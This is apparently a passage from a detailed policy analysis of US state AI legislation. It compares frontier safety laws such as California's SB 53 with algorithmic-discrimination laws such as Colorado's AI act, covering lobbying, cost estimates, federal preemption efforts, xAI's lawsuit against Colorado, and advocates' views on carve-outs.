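The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, opposed RAISE and New York's broad discrimination bill, the New York AI Act, in a single memo. The coalition planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork against such bills, according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. Because the campaign opposed both bills, it can't explain why only RAISE passed, unless legislators found its arguments more convincing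 against the New York AI Act.

Compliance costs and lobbying may explain the difference, because the complaint that regulation burdens small firms applies more to discrimination laws than to frontier safety laws. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of a small AI company called Thumper.ai, told SecurityWeek in 2024 that the definitions and restrictions in Colorado's law would harm innovation. The law's small-business exemption covered companies that used AI systems but not those that built them, so small developers would have had new duties. Colorado startups also said that larger AI companies could manage the requirements, and SecurityWeek reported that those companies were "more or less" on board.

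SB 53 avoided the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers. CalChamber, CCIA and the trade group TechNet then objected to the revenue threshold in a joint letter, arguing that small developers can build dangerous models too. The state's expert working group had already made this point, which is reasonable on safety grounds. But acting on it would have given hundreds of startups a reason to join the opposition.

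### Did developers accept what they already did?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. Anthropic also had a competitive reason to want the law. It wrote that developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs without the law, whereas a legal duty would create "a level playing field".

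Existing practice was not enough to win OpenAI's support for SB 53. The company warned lawmakers they might be creating "the CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that critics blame for blocking housing in California. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a column sympathetic to the industry, Albergotti (2025) says AI companies opposed the bill because they saw it as the first step on a slippery slope. They seem to have worried more about what the state might require later than about having to publish a document in 2026.

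The fight over SB 1047 also fits this explanation poorly. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety supported the bill, said in 2024 that most companies were already doing safety testing, yet many of them fought it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on how to scale models responsibly. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the penalties and required precautions changed much more than the companies' practices did. Anthropic made this point in its letter when it welcomed disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

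Existing frameworks kept the cost of complying with SB 53 low, but the industry as a whole had not accepted the law in 2025. Anthropic was the only large frontier developer on the list of registered supporters that year. OpenAI came to support the law only in 2026, after the Hugging Face hack.

### Safety groups as sponsors

In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, which began as a youth movement on AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. More than 50 organizations registered in support, including unions, children's groups and many groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Midas Project. Redwood and the Midas Project had therefore already supported the bill when Redwood investigated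 the OpenAI hack and the Midas Project made its accusation against OpenAI.

Some of these groups have wealthy backers. Goldman reports that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to effective altruism, a movement very concerned about AI causing human extinction. Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn had funded other supporters of SB 1047. Y Combinator head Garry Tan dismissed the list as "EA just doing EA things". His comment doesn't address the bill's merits, and his side also had plenty of money.

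Wilson's theory gives these groups an important role because almost nobody has a personal stake large enough to spend months lobbying for laws to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Donors paid people to do it. The groups' support was probably necessary to get the bills written and introduced, including the California bill that the industry weakened. But it wasn't enough to get a strong bill signed, since groups of this kind had also backed SB 1047, which failed.

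The discrimination bills had organized supporters too. AB 1018's main backers, the Service Employees International Union and TechEquity Action, also registered in support of SB 53. The same legislature passed SB 53 but not AB 1018, so a lack of powerful supporters is a poor explanation for AB 1018's failure.

### Were the costs inflated?

Supporters of Colorado's 2024 act had good reason to distrust the cost estimates, because official figures for the state's own agencies changed wildly:

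| Date | Measure | Estimated cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 24-205, the original act | No new resources for any agency |
| August 2025 | The same act | $2.5 million to $5 million |
| August 2025 | SB 25B-004, the proposed rewrite | $4.4 million, then $7.1 million a year |
| May 2026 | SB 26-189, the replacement as introduced | About $121,000, in the first year only |

The range for the original act comes from a state presentation that Denver7, a local television station, reported on. The range stunned Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the act, who remembered the 2024 fiscal note. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's estimate for the proposed rewrite included almost 49 full-time staff by the second year. According to Colorado Politics' *Senate committee gives green (well, maybe yellow) light to artificial intelligence bill* (2025), much of the committee debate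 was about that cost, and the committee passed the bill 4–3.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) gives an innocent explanation for part of the rise. In 2024 the analysts assumed the act wouldn't apply to any existing state system, because those systems mostly followed fixed rules programmed by people. Software companies then added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state had to find and assess them. The drop in 2026 is partly an accounting effect, because the analysts assumed the regular budget already included enough money to begin complying with the original act.

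California's estimated costs to businesses also fell sharply, but for a clearer reason. The privacy agency narrowed its draft rules in May 2025, and its ten-year estimate dropped from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The National Law Review reported savings of 83% on the rules for automated decisions. Much of that probably came from excluding software that merely helps a person decide. Newsom had written to the agency to welcome the narrowing.

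CalChamber thought even the original estimate was too low. Its *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) cites an analysis that starts from a projected 7% rise in California's economic output, worth $400 billion a year by 2036. If the rules stifled a small fraction of the use of decision software, it argues, the state would lose tens of billions of dollars a year. This follows only if that much growth depends on such software and the rules would stop companies from adopting it. An employer that posts a notice and keeps using its résumé screener, for example, would not reduce that growth.

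Not every industry claim was inflated, as the cost estimate from California's Realtors was roughly in line with the official one. In comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency, they said that audits and risk assessments could cost more than "tens of thousands of dollars per entity". Narrowing the rules saved businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, leaving an average cost of about $24,000 each if the number of businesses stayed the same.

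The agency's estimate of $282 billion in benefits over ten years gives little support to the case for algorithmic-discrimination laws. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, the estimate rests largely on the crime that cybersecurity audits and risk assessments would prevent. It doesn't include a value for fairer hiring programs to the people who would no longer be rejected.

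Another reply is that civil rights law already imposes much of the duty. If an employer is liable when its software unlawfully rejects women, a careful employer should already be testing that software, and requiring the test by law adds little to its costs. This is fair for large employers with good lawyers, but a retailer that has never tested its software would still have to pay for a first assessment, even if existing law already gave it a reason to do one. The Colorado startups drew a different conclusion and proposed strengthening existing anti-discrimination law instead.

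Existing law clearly makes employers, lenders and landlords liable for discrimination, but how it applies to the companies that build their software is less settled. A new liability rule could therefore cost a developer much more than it costs an employer. That would explain why large technology companies fought over liability in Colorado after other businesses had, according to Rodriguez, agreed to a deal. The 2026 replacement law confirmed that developers are liable, but only within limits, and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favor of it.

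## Did federal opposition and constitutional doubts fall harder on discrimination laws?

Federal opposition did fall harder on discrimination laws. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Donald Trump named only one, Colorado's 2024 act. It was also the first state AI law that his Justice Department fought in court. But most of the setbacks for discrimination laws came before the order, so the order can't explain them. The frontier laws are more vulnerable than this record suggests, because they consist mostly of disclosure duties and because a 2026 House proposal targeted state rules on AI development.

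### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard. In it, he complains that differing state laws are hard for start-ups to follow, that some reach beyond their own state's borders, and that states increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models. His only example is Colorado's act, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

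If the program in the résumé example lowers people's scores for using the word "women's", fixing that should make its results more accurate. Trump's objection applies to a different case, in which the scores correctly predict who will do the job well but still differ between men and women. Changing those scores to close the gap would make them false. Colorado's act didn't require this, since employers can generally defend an accurate, job-related test, but an employer worried about being sued might change the scores anyway.

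The order names no frontier law, though a draft that leaked on November 19 (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reportedly also singled out California's SB 53. Trump gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs", which is how he describes Colorado's act, and laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The second category could still cover SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

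A state with a law on the Commerce Department's list could be sued or lose money. Trump ordered the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, whether or not Commerce lists them. The Justice Department set it up in a January 9 memo, according to S&P Global.

The money comes from a $42.45 billion federal program for building broadband networks. About $21 billion was left over, and Trump wanted states with onerous AI laws to lose their share of it, as far as federal law allowed. He also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants. Under those conditions, a state could keep its AI law but would have to promise not to enforce it during the grant. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations since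 2016 than any other state.

Fortune (2026) reports that the White House promised not to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That promise is hard to reconcile with the attack on Colorado's act, which is titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), thought federal agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption and advised companies to keep complying with state law. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, but he can direct federal lawyers and try to withhold grants, both of which take time.

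### The missing list

It is unclear whether Commerce published its list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says it did so on March 11, naming both Colorado's act and SB 53. If that were right, a frontier law would be an official target too. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the review. The law firm Proskauer, in *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026), also found nothing public after the deadline. The wiki's date is therefore very probably wrong, though Commerce may have published the list later.

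The delay matters for frontier laws in particular. Under the order, the Federal Communications Commission must begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but its 90-day deadline to do so doesn't start until the list is issued.

The funding threat has moved just as slowly. The Commerce agency that runs the broadband program was supposed to say by March 11 which states might lose money, but on March 6 it said it needed more time (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that the money would still reach the states, and in April he promised guidance within two months (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’*, 2026). In September the agency assigned some of the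 money to homes and businesses that earlier bidding had missed, but said further guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for the program, wrote that an executive order can't override the law that funded it. Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* quotes his warning that the condition could tie up the program in years of lawsuits.

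The threat of losing federal funds can influence states even if no funds are withheld. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that this risk made Virginia lawmakers hold back that year. But New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law the following July, even though both states had broadband money at stake.

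### Can obeying a state law deceive consumers?

Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that summer and took comments until July 31.

The FTC's theory starts from the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Consumers expect an AI system to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly distorts the system's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving them. If a state law forces a company to distort the answers, it can't obey both laws, and the federal one prevails. The FTC used Colorado's 2024 act as its example, although Colorado had replaced the act in May.

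The FTC's argument is weak where it assumes secrecy. Colorado's act made developers and deployers publish statements on how they managed the risk of discrimination, so a company that obeyed it would have had trouble hiding what it was doing. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC hadn't shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone and that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the act never expressly required ideological bias. Miller and Whitford's *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (2026) reports that even some supporters of preemption thought the proposal raised free-speech problems or might not work.

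This theory would apply poorly to a frontier law like SB 53, which makes developers describe their precautions but doesn't restrict what their models can output.

### xAI's claims against Colorado

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary with the court docket, counts six claims under four parts of the Constitution.

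In its complaint, xAI (2026) calls Colorado's act an effort to embed the state's preferred views in AI systems by banning speech it dislikes and making developers conform to an official orthodoxy. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) says the complaint treats both changes to a model's output and the required disclosures as compelled speech. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that xAI relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

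Colorado can answer that its act regulated decisions. An employer who rejects a nurse because she is a woman can't defend the rejection as free speech, even if software produced her score. The act also generally excluded chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language, provided they had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content and weren't a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so most conversations with Grok could have fallen outside the act. xAI might object that this exclusion rewards developers for banning speech the state dislikes. That objection is fair for a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a program that ranks job applicants.

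xAI's interstate commerce argument is that Colorado's act unconstitutionally regulates business done entirely in other states, because it applies whenever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, wherever that happens. xAI has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026)).

The claim looks much stronger in unusual cases, such as when a Denver resident applies for a job in Dallas, than as a reason to strike down the whole act. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. Colorado's act, like the pork law, treated local and out-of-state companies alike, so xAI would probably have to show that the burden on interstate business clearly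 outweighed the benefit to Coloradans.

According to Baker Botts, xAI argues that the act is vague because it leaves terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" undefined. The act does define the first two in detail. Courts have long applied its main standard, reasonable care, to doctors and drivers, and they tolerate more uncertainty in business rules with civil penalties than in criminal laws. The act doesn't define "historical discrimination", but the term appears in an exemption, so the vagueness makes it harder to know who is exempt.

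**Equal protection.** xAI's strongest argument is also against that exemption. Under the act, a company did not commit algorithmic discrimination if it used AI solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI says this accepts discrimination that favors the groups Colorado prefers. The Supreme Court has become very skeptical of race-based exceptions.

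Colorado could reply that the exemption allows an employer to widen the pool but not to choose from it by race or sex. The exemption would let a hospital use AI to advertise nursing jobs to more men, but older civil rights law would still govern whom it hired. A court could also strike down the exemption and keep the rest of the law, in which case xAI would win its strongest argument but still have to exercise reasonable care.

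### The Justice Department's argument

On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case and went further, objecting to the duty itself. It argues that Colorado violates equal protection by requiring companies to prevent *unintentional* disparate impacts and by exempting diversity programs (Justice Department, 2026).

According to the complaint, which the Clearinghouse quotes, a deployer must monitor its system's results and assess the risk of unlawful differences. Some disparities are inevitable, so a company that fears liability will adjust the system to remove them. The complaint argues that the state's requirement to prevent discrimination will therefore lead the company to make decisions by race and sex.

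In the résumé example, the program passes 60 women and would have to pass 80 to meet the four-fifths guideline. An employer could reach 80 by lowering the passing score for women until 20 more passed. That would be a decision based on sex, which is the kind of decision the department says the act encourages.

But the employer could instead make the program ignore the word "women's" and judge everyone by the same new rule. If 20 more women then pass, they have met the same passing score as the men. The employer counted applicants by sex to find the problem but didn't choose them by sex. Since 1991, federal law has also expressly barred employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. An act against unlawful discrimination can't sensibly have required employers to break that rule.

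The department has a credible precedent in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal race discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over the exam's disparate impact. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was compatible with equal protection.

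The same decision let employers consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. The assessment Colorado required before a program went into use is similar to that design work. The yearly reviews are harder to defend on this basis if an employer responds to them by discarding results it doesn't like. On balance, the act seems to have required nothing unconstitutional of a careful employer, though careless employers may have been tempted to discard results in this way.

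If the department's broad argument succeeded, it would threaten much more than AI law. Federal employment law has recognized disparate impact since 1971, and Illinois's employment law and New Jersey's rules are based on the same idea.

The equal-protection claim also made it easy for the department to join the lawsuit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The judge granted the department's unopposed request the day it was made. A company suing over SB 53 would have no obvious equal-protection claim, so the department would need another way to challenge the law in court, such as a lawsuit by the task force.

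### The pause that covers the new law

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement because the parties, including Colorado, had asked for it. They said legislators might soon change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

The order in the docket bars the attorney general from starting enforcement, including an investigation, under the 2024 act or any replacement enacted in the same session, which includes the 2026 law. It applies to any violation, not only xAI's, that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues.

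xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Suppose Colorado adopts them on December 31, xAI files on January 28, and the judge denies the request on April 30. The attorney general could then pursue only violations after May 14. A hospital that put up no notice in January, February or March would face no penalty from him for those months. If the rules come later, so does everything else.

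*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) likewise described enforcement as suspended in October. The docket showed no ruling or injunction request as of November 16. The pause doesn't stop people from suing under older civil rights law.

The 2026 law dropped the duty of care that xAI and the Justice Department had challenged, and most of its remaining requirements concern disclosure. If xAI continues its lawsuit, it may end up arguing that the law unconstitutionally compels disclosure, which is also the obvious constitutional argument against a frontier law.

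### How exposed are the frontier laws?

| Legal argument | Against a discrimination law like Colorado's 2024 act | Against a frontier law like SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Covers its disclosures and, on xAI's theory, model outputs | Covers its public reports, which are most of the law |
| Interstate commerce | A state regulates software made elsewhere | A state regulates how developers elsewhere manage risk |
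| Vagueness | "Reasonable care", "historical discrimination" | "Materially" greater catastrophic risk |
| Equal protection | Disparate-impact duty and diversity exemption | No obvious claim |
| Federal ban on deception | The FTC's example | Little to object to |

The First Amendment is the most serious problem for frontier laws. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, such as the ingredients of a food. They are more suspicious of laws that require a company to give an opinion on a disputed subject. SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts, such as the languages a model supports. It also requires large developers to publish a summary of their judgment on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

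Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, raise constitutional doubts about the state's frontier law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report how their products might expose children to harmful material. A frontier framework resembles those reports because a company must describe a danger and say what it is doing about it.

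California can credibly reply that both of those laws concerned what people say and read online, while SB 53 deals mainly with physical harm and large-scale damage. A chemical plant usually can't refuse on free-speech grounds to file a plan for preventing explosions. SB 53 also largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain and penalizes them for breaking their own promises, which looks more like ordinary enforcement against false advertising. The state receives incident reports in confidence, so requiring them is easier to defend than forcing developers to publish.

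The closest test so far concerns another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. xAI sued over that law too. A trial court refused to block it, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California argues that the law serves an important interest in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A win for California would help the defense of SB 53, but not decisively, because a list of data sources is more factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

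A successful court challenge to disclosure requirements would damage a frontier law more than it would have damaged Colorado's 2024 act. The Colorado act would have kept its duty of care even if a court had struck down every disclosure it required. Without its public disclosures, SB 53 would keep little more than whistleblower protections and confidential reports.

xAI has not been shy about suing states. Besides the Colorado and training-data cases, it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court refused to block the law, largely because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed. None of these three suits targets a frontier safety law, even though xAI almost certainly counts as a large developer under SB 53. It may simply not mind SB 53 enough, since it can comply by publishing documents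 that large developers mostly published already. Other developers might still sue, especially after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

### Congress turns to AI development

In Congress, the frontier laws have been at greater risk than the discrimination laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that would have covered both kinds, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a four-page framework, which Axios describes as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

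Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then drafted a bill that would preempt state rules on AI *development* for three years. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would all be at risk because they impose duties on the companies that build models. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment would probably survive because it governs how employers use the software. Colorado's 2026 law might lose its requirement that developers give documents to their customers but keep its requirement that employers notify applicants.

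Such a ban starting on January 1, 2027 would have covered the first three years of the New York and Illinois laws, including the Illinois audits due in 2028 and 2029. Fortune reported in June that key members of both parties had responded with "withering criticism" to a new bipartisan House draft, evidently this one.

Later federal bills would leave states more room to regulate. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December.

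The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, would draw the line differently from the Obernolte–Trahan draft and wants Congress to separate protections such as child safety and transparency from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Under that approach, SB 53 would have a decent chance of surviving, while Colorado's 2024 act would have had none. The administration hasn't applied this distinction consistently, since its order also targets compelled disclosure.

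### The order came too late

Trump's order can't have caused these setbacks to discrimination laws, because they all came before he signed it. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill more than eight months earlier. The sponsor of Texas's bill had dropped its duty of care by March 2025, Colorado postponed its act that August, and AB 1018's author held the California bill back in September.

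Earlier federal policy may have had some influence on Youngkin, and Texas's governor had the proposed ten-year ban in mind when he signed. But that ban threatened frontier laws just as much, so it does little to explain why discrimination laws fared worse. It had also failed by the time Colorado voted to delay its discrimination law.

Colorado's replacement law is the main case in which federal pressure could have mattered. The Colorado General Assembly's briefing *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's order singled out the state. xAI sued 22 days before the sponsors introduced the replacement, and the Justice Department joined the suit a week before the introduction. This probably weakened those who still wanted to save the duty of care. But legislators had been trying to rewrite the act for two years, and the expected rewrite was one reason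 for the court's pause.

The clearest sign of federal pressure stopping a bill comes from Utah, where a frontier safety bill, rather than a discrimination bill, stalled within days of the White House letter.

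## Did fairness advocates see the frontier laws as carve-outs?

Fairness advocates mostly did not see the frontier laws as carve-outs. In 2024 some researchers complained that SB 1047, the California frontier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, ignored everyday harms such as biased hiring software. But the big civil-rights, consumer and labor groups don't appear to have called any of the three enacted frontier laws a carve-out, and several supported California's. Their harshest criticism was of a 2026 draft bill in Congress.

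A carve-out leaves some harms, firms or laws outside a rule. Someone who calls a frontier law a carve-out could mean any of three things:

- The law defines risk so narrowly that everyday harms, such as discrimination, fall outside it.
- Politicians passed the law so that they could claim to have acted on AI while they dropped the discrimination bills.
- In a federal deal, Congress might keep rules for frontier models and give up civil-rights rules.

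After President Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Maya Wiley accused the administration of "making hollow carveouts", according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*. She was referring to the order's exemptions for certain kinds of state law, not to the frontier laws. Wiley heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organizations that has pushed hard for rules on biased AI. If the frontier laws had angered civil-rights groups, the Leadership Conference would have been likely to say so.

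### Harms outside the definition

The narrow complaint that frontier laws leave out discrimination is true, because these laws measure catastrophic risk in deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

Just after the legislature passed SB 1047, Alex Hanna told KQED that the bill showed lawmakers paying too much attention to existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and too little to specific forms of discrimination. Hanna was head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit that former Google AI ethics researchers created. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination. She also wanted government standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors adopt.

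Evelina Ayrapetyan made a similar argument in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024). She was a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, and had testified for AB 2930, California's 2024 discrimination bill. She contrasted the "hypothetical future harms" that SB 1047 targeted with the harms of decision software, which she called well known.

Ayrapetyan's best example was another bill, AB 2013, which makes developers disclose what data they used to train their systems. It originally covered decision software as well as generative AI. Legislators cut the decision software, and both chambers then passed the bill unanimously. That cut was a carve-out, and it fits the pattern of legislators avoiding rules on decision software. But AB 2013 is not a frontier safety law, and Ayrapetyan didn't say who had asked for the cut.

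Others who wanted a discrimination law were friendlier to SB 1047. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports AI regulation, told ABC News that it was "great to see" a focus on preventing harm before products reach the market. She added that many current risks remained unaddressed, including biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, considered the passage of SB 1047 important progress, though she told KQED that California's AI rules still had "gaping holes".

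Hanna's objection is much stronger than Gordon's. A legislature can add to an incomplete frontier bill by passing a second one, but passing a bill that absorbs attention that should have gone to discrimination does some harm. European Union officials, who were advising California lawmakers behind the scenes, apparently shared Gordon's view. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the EU's San Francisco office, said that AB 2930, SB 1047 and a bill on labeling AI-generated content would together achieve most of what the EU's AI Act set out to do, but all three failed that year.

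California legislators knew they were leaving out bias when they took up SB 53, the frontier bill that became law in 2025. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed bias among the risks of frontier models and said it had already had effects in the real world. The committee said some other risks, particularly widespread harm by malicious users and loss of human control, were less established and still debated by scientists. SB 53 deals mostly with these other risks.

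In its defense, the committee described an "evidence dilemma," in which a state that acts early may waste effort, but one that waits for proof may be too late. This is a reasonable argument for SB 53, but it doesn't explain why the state should wait to act on discrimination, where the committee itself says the evidence already exists.

A better reason for leaving discrimination out of SB 53 is that including it would have done little good. A program that learns to rank applicants from an employer's old résumés needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so its developer would have had no duties even if the law's definition of risk had included bias. The employer would have had none either. An expanded SB 53 might have made OpenAI describe how it tests its models for bias, which could help when a hiring tool is built on one. But the women in the résumé example would still have needed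 something like AB 1018, California's 2025 discrimination bill.

Such criticism seems to have faded after 2024. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits Illinois's SB 315 with "pushing the bounds of frontier AI regulation" through its yearly outside audits. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Ayrapetyan had been a fellow, supported SB 53. By then California had dropped SB 1047's heaviest duties, so the group may have changed its mind or liked the new bill better.

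### Were the frontier laws political cover?

The text of a law can't settle whether it was meant as cover, because that is a claim about motives. The closest thing to a public accusation came in 2024 from Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group. In *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, the group accused the governor of advertising 17 AI bills he had signed while saying little or nothing about the stronger technology bills he had vetoed. It said he had listened to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world."

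But one of the vetoed bills was SB 1047, a frontier bill. In this account, Newsom used milder AI laws as political cover for vetoing it.

Events in 2025 would have supported the accusation better. Newsom signed SB 53 shortly after AB 1018 stalled and two weeks before he vetoed SB 7, the bill on automated firing and discipline. An advocate could easily have argued that California had protected people from speculative harms such as AI-enabled bioweapons but not from hiring software already in use.

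EPIC, a privacy group that had supported AB 1018, didn't describe SB 53 as a carve-out when two of its staff reviewed the whole session in October 2025. In *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) covered both SB 53 and SB 7 but didn't connect them. They called SB 53 a "pared down" version of SB 1047 that had lost several testing and safety requirements, and said SB 7 would have put "basic guardrails" around automated decisions at work. Their complaint about SB 53 was that it had become weaker, which many safety groups also thought. When EPIC criticized Colorado's retreat the next year, it pointed to gaps in the replacement law itself.

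In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez promoted seven bills at a single press conference in May 2025, including the RAISE Act, the state's frontier bill, and her own New York AI Act, a broad bill on automated decisions. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025), RAISE's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, spoke there about their bill. The state AFL-CIO and EPIC joined them, and EPIC's Kara Williams praised Gonzalez for protecting people from discrimination.

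The following month, the legislature passed RAISE but not the New York AI Act. Supporters of the whole package could reasonably have felt let down. If any said so publicly, the complaint got little notice.

Illinois doesn't fit the accusation that states passed frontier laws as a substitute for discrimination laws. Its legislators banned discriminatory AI in employment in 2024, two years before they passed their frontier law.

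In California, the supporters of AB 1018 were best placed to notice if SB 53 was a carve-out, and they were helping SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1018, chaired the committee that heard SB 53 the day before she postponed her own bill. The sponsors of AB 1018, TechEquity Action and the union SEIU, backed SB 53 before their own bill stalled, so their support doesn't show how they felt afterward. But in June 2026 both SEIU and TechEquity signed a letter that called federal proposals based on the frontier laws "legitimate". They probably wouldn't have signed it if they had come to blame SB 53 for their bill's failure.

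SB 53 may still have made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 7 or discourage AB 1018, because it gave him an AI safety law to point to. A statement from a legislator or an aide that one AI bill was enough for the year would be good evidence of this, but nobody has produced any.

### Who supported which bill?

Groups filed positions on both California bills in the same weeks, so the state's official lists allow a more direct comparison. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists 57 supporters of AB 1018 as of September 8, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 56 for SB 53, although three of those entries are versions of Encode, a youth-led AI group.

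Seven groups supported both SB 53 and AB 1018: SEIU, TechEquity, the state labor federation, Common Sense Media, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy and the Tech Oversight Project. No civil-rights, consumer or labor group registered against SB 53. Its nine registered opponents and critics were all business groups, and eight of them also opposed AB 1018.

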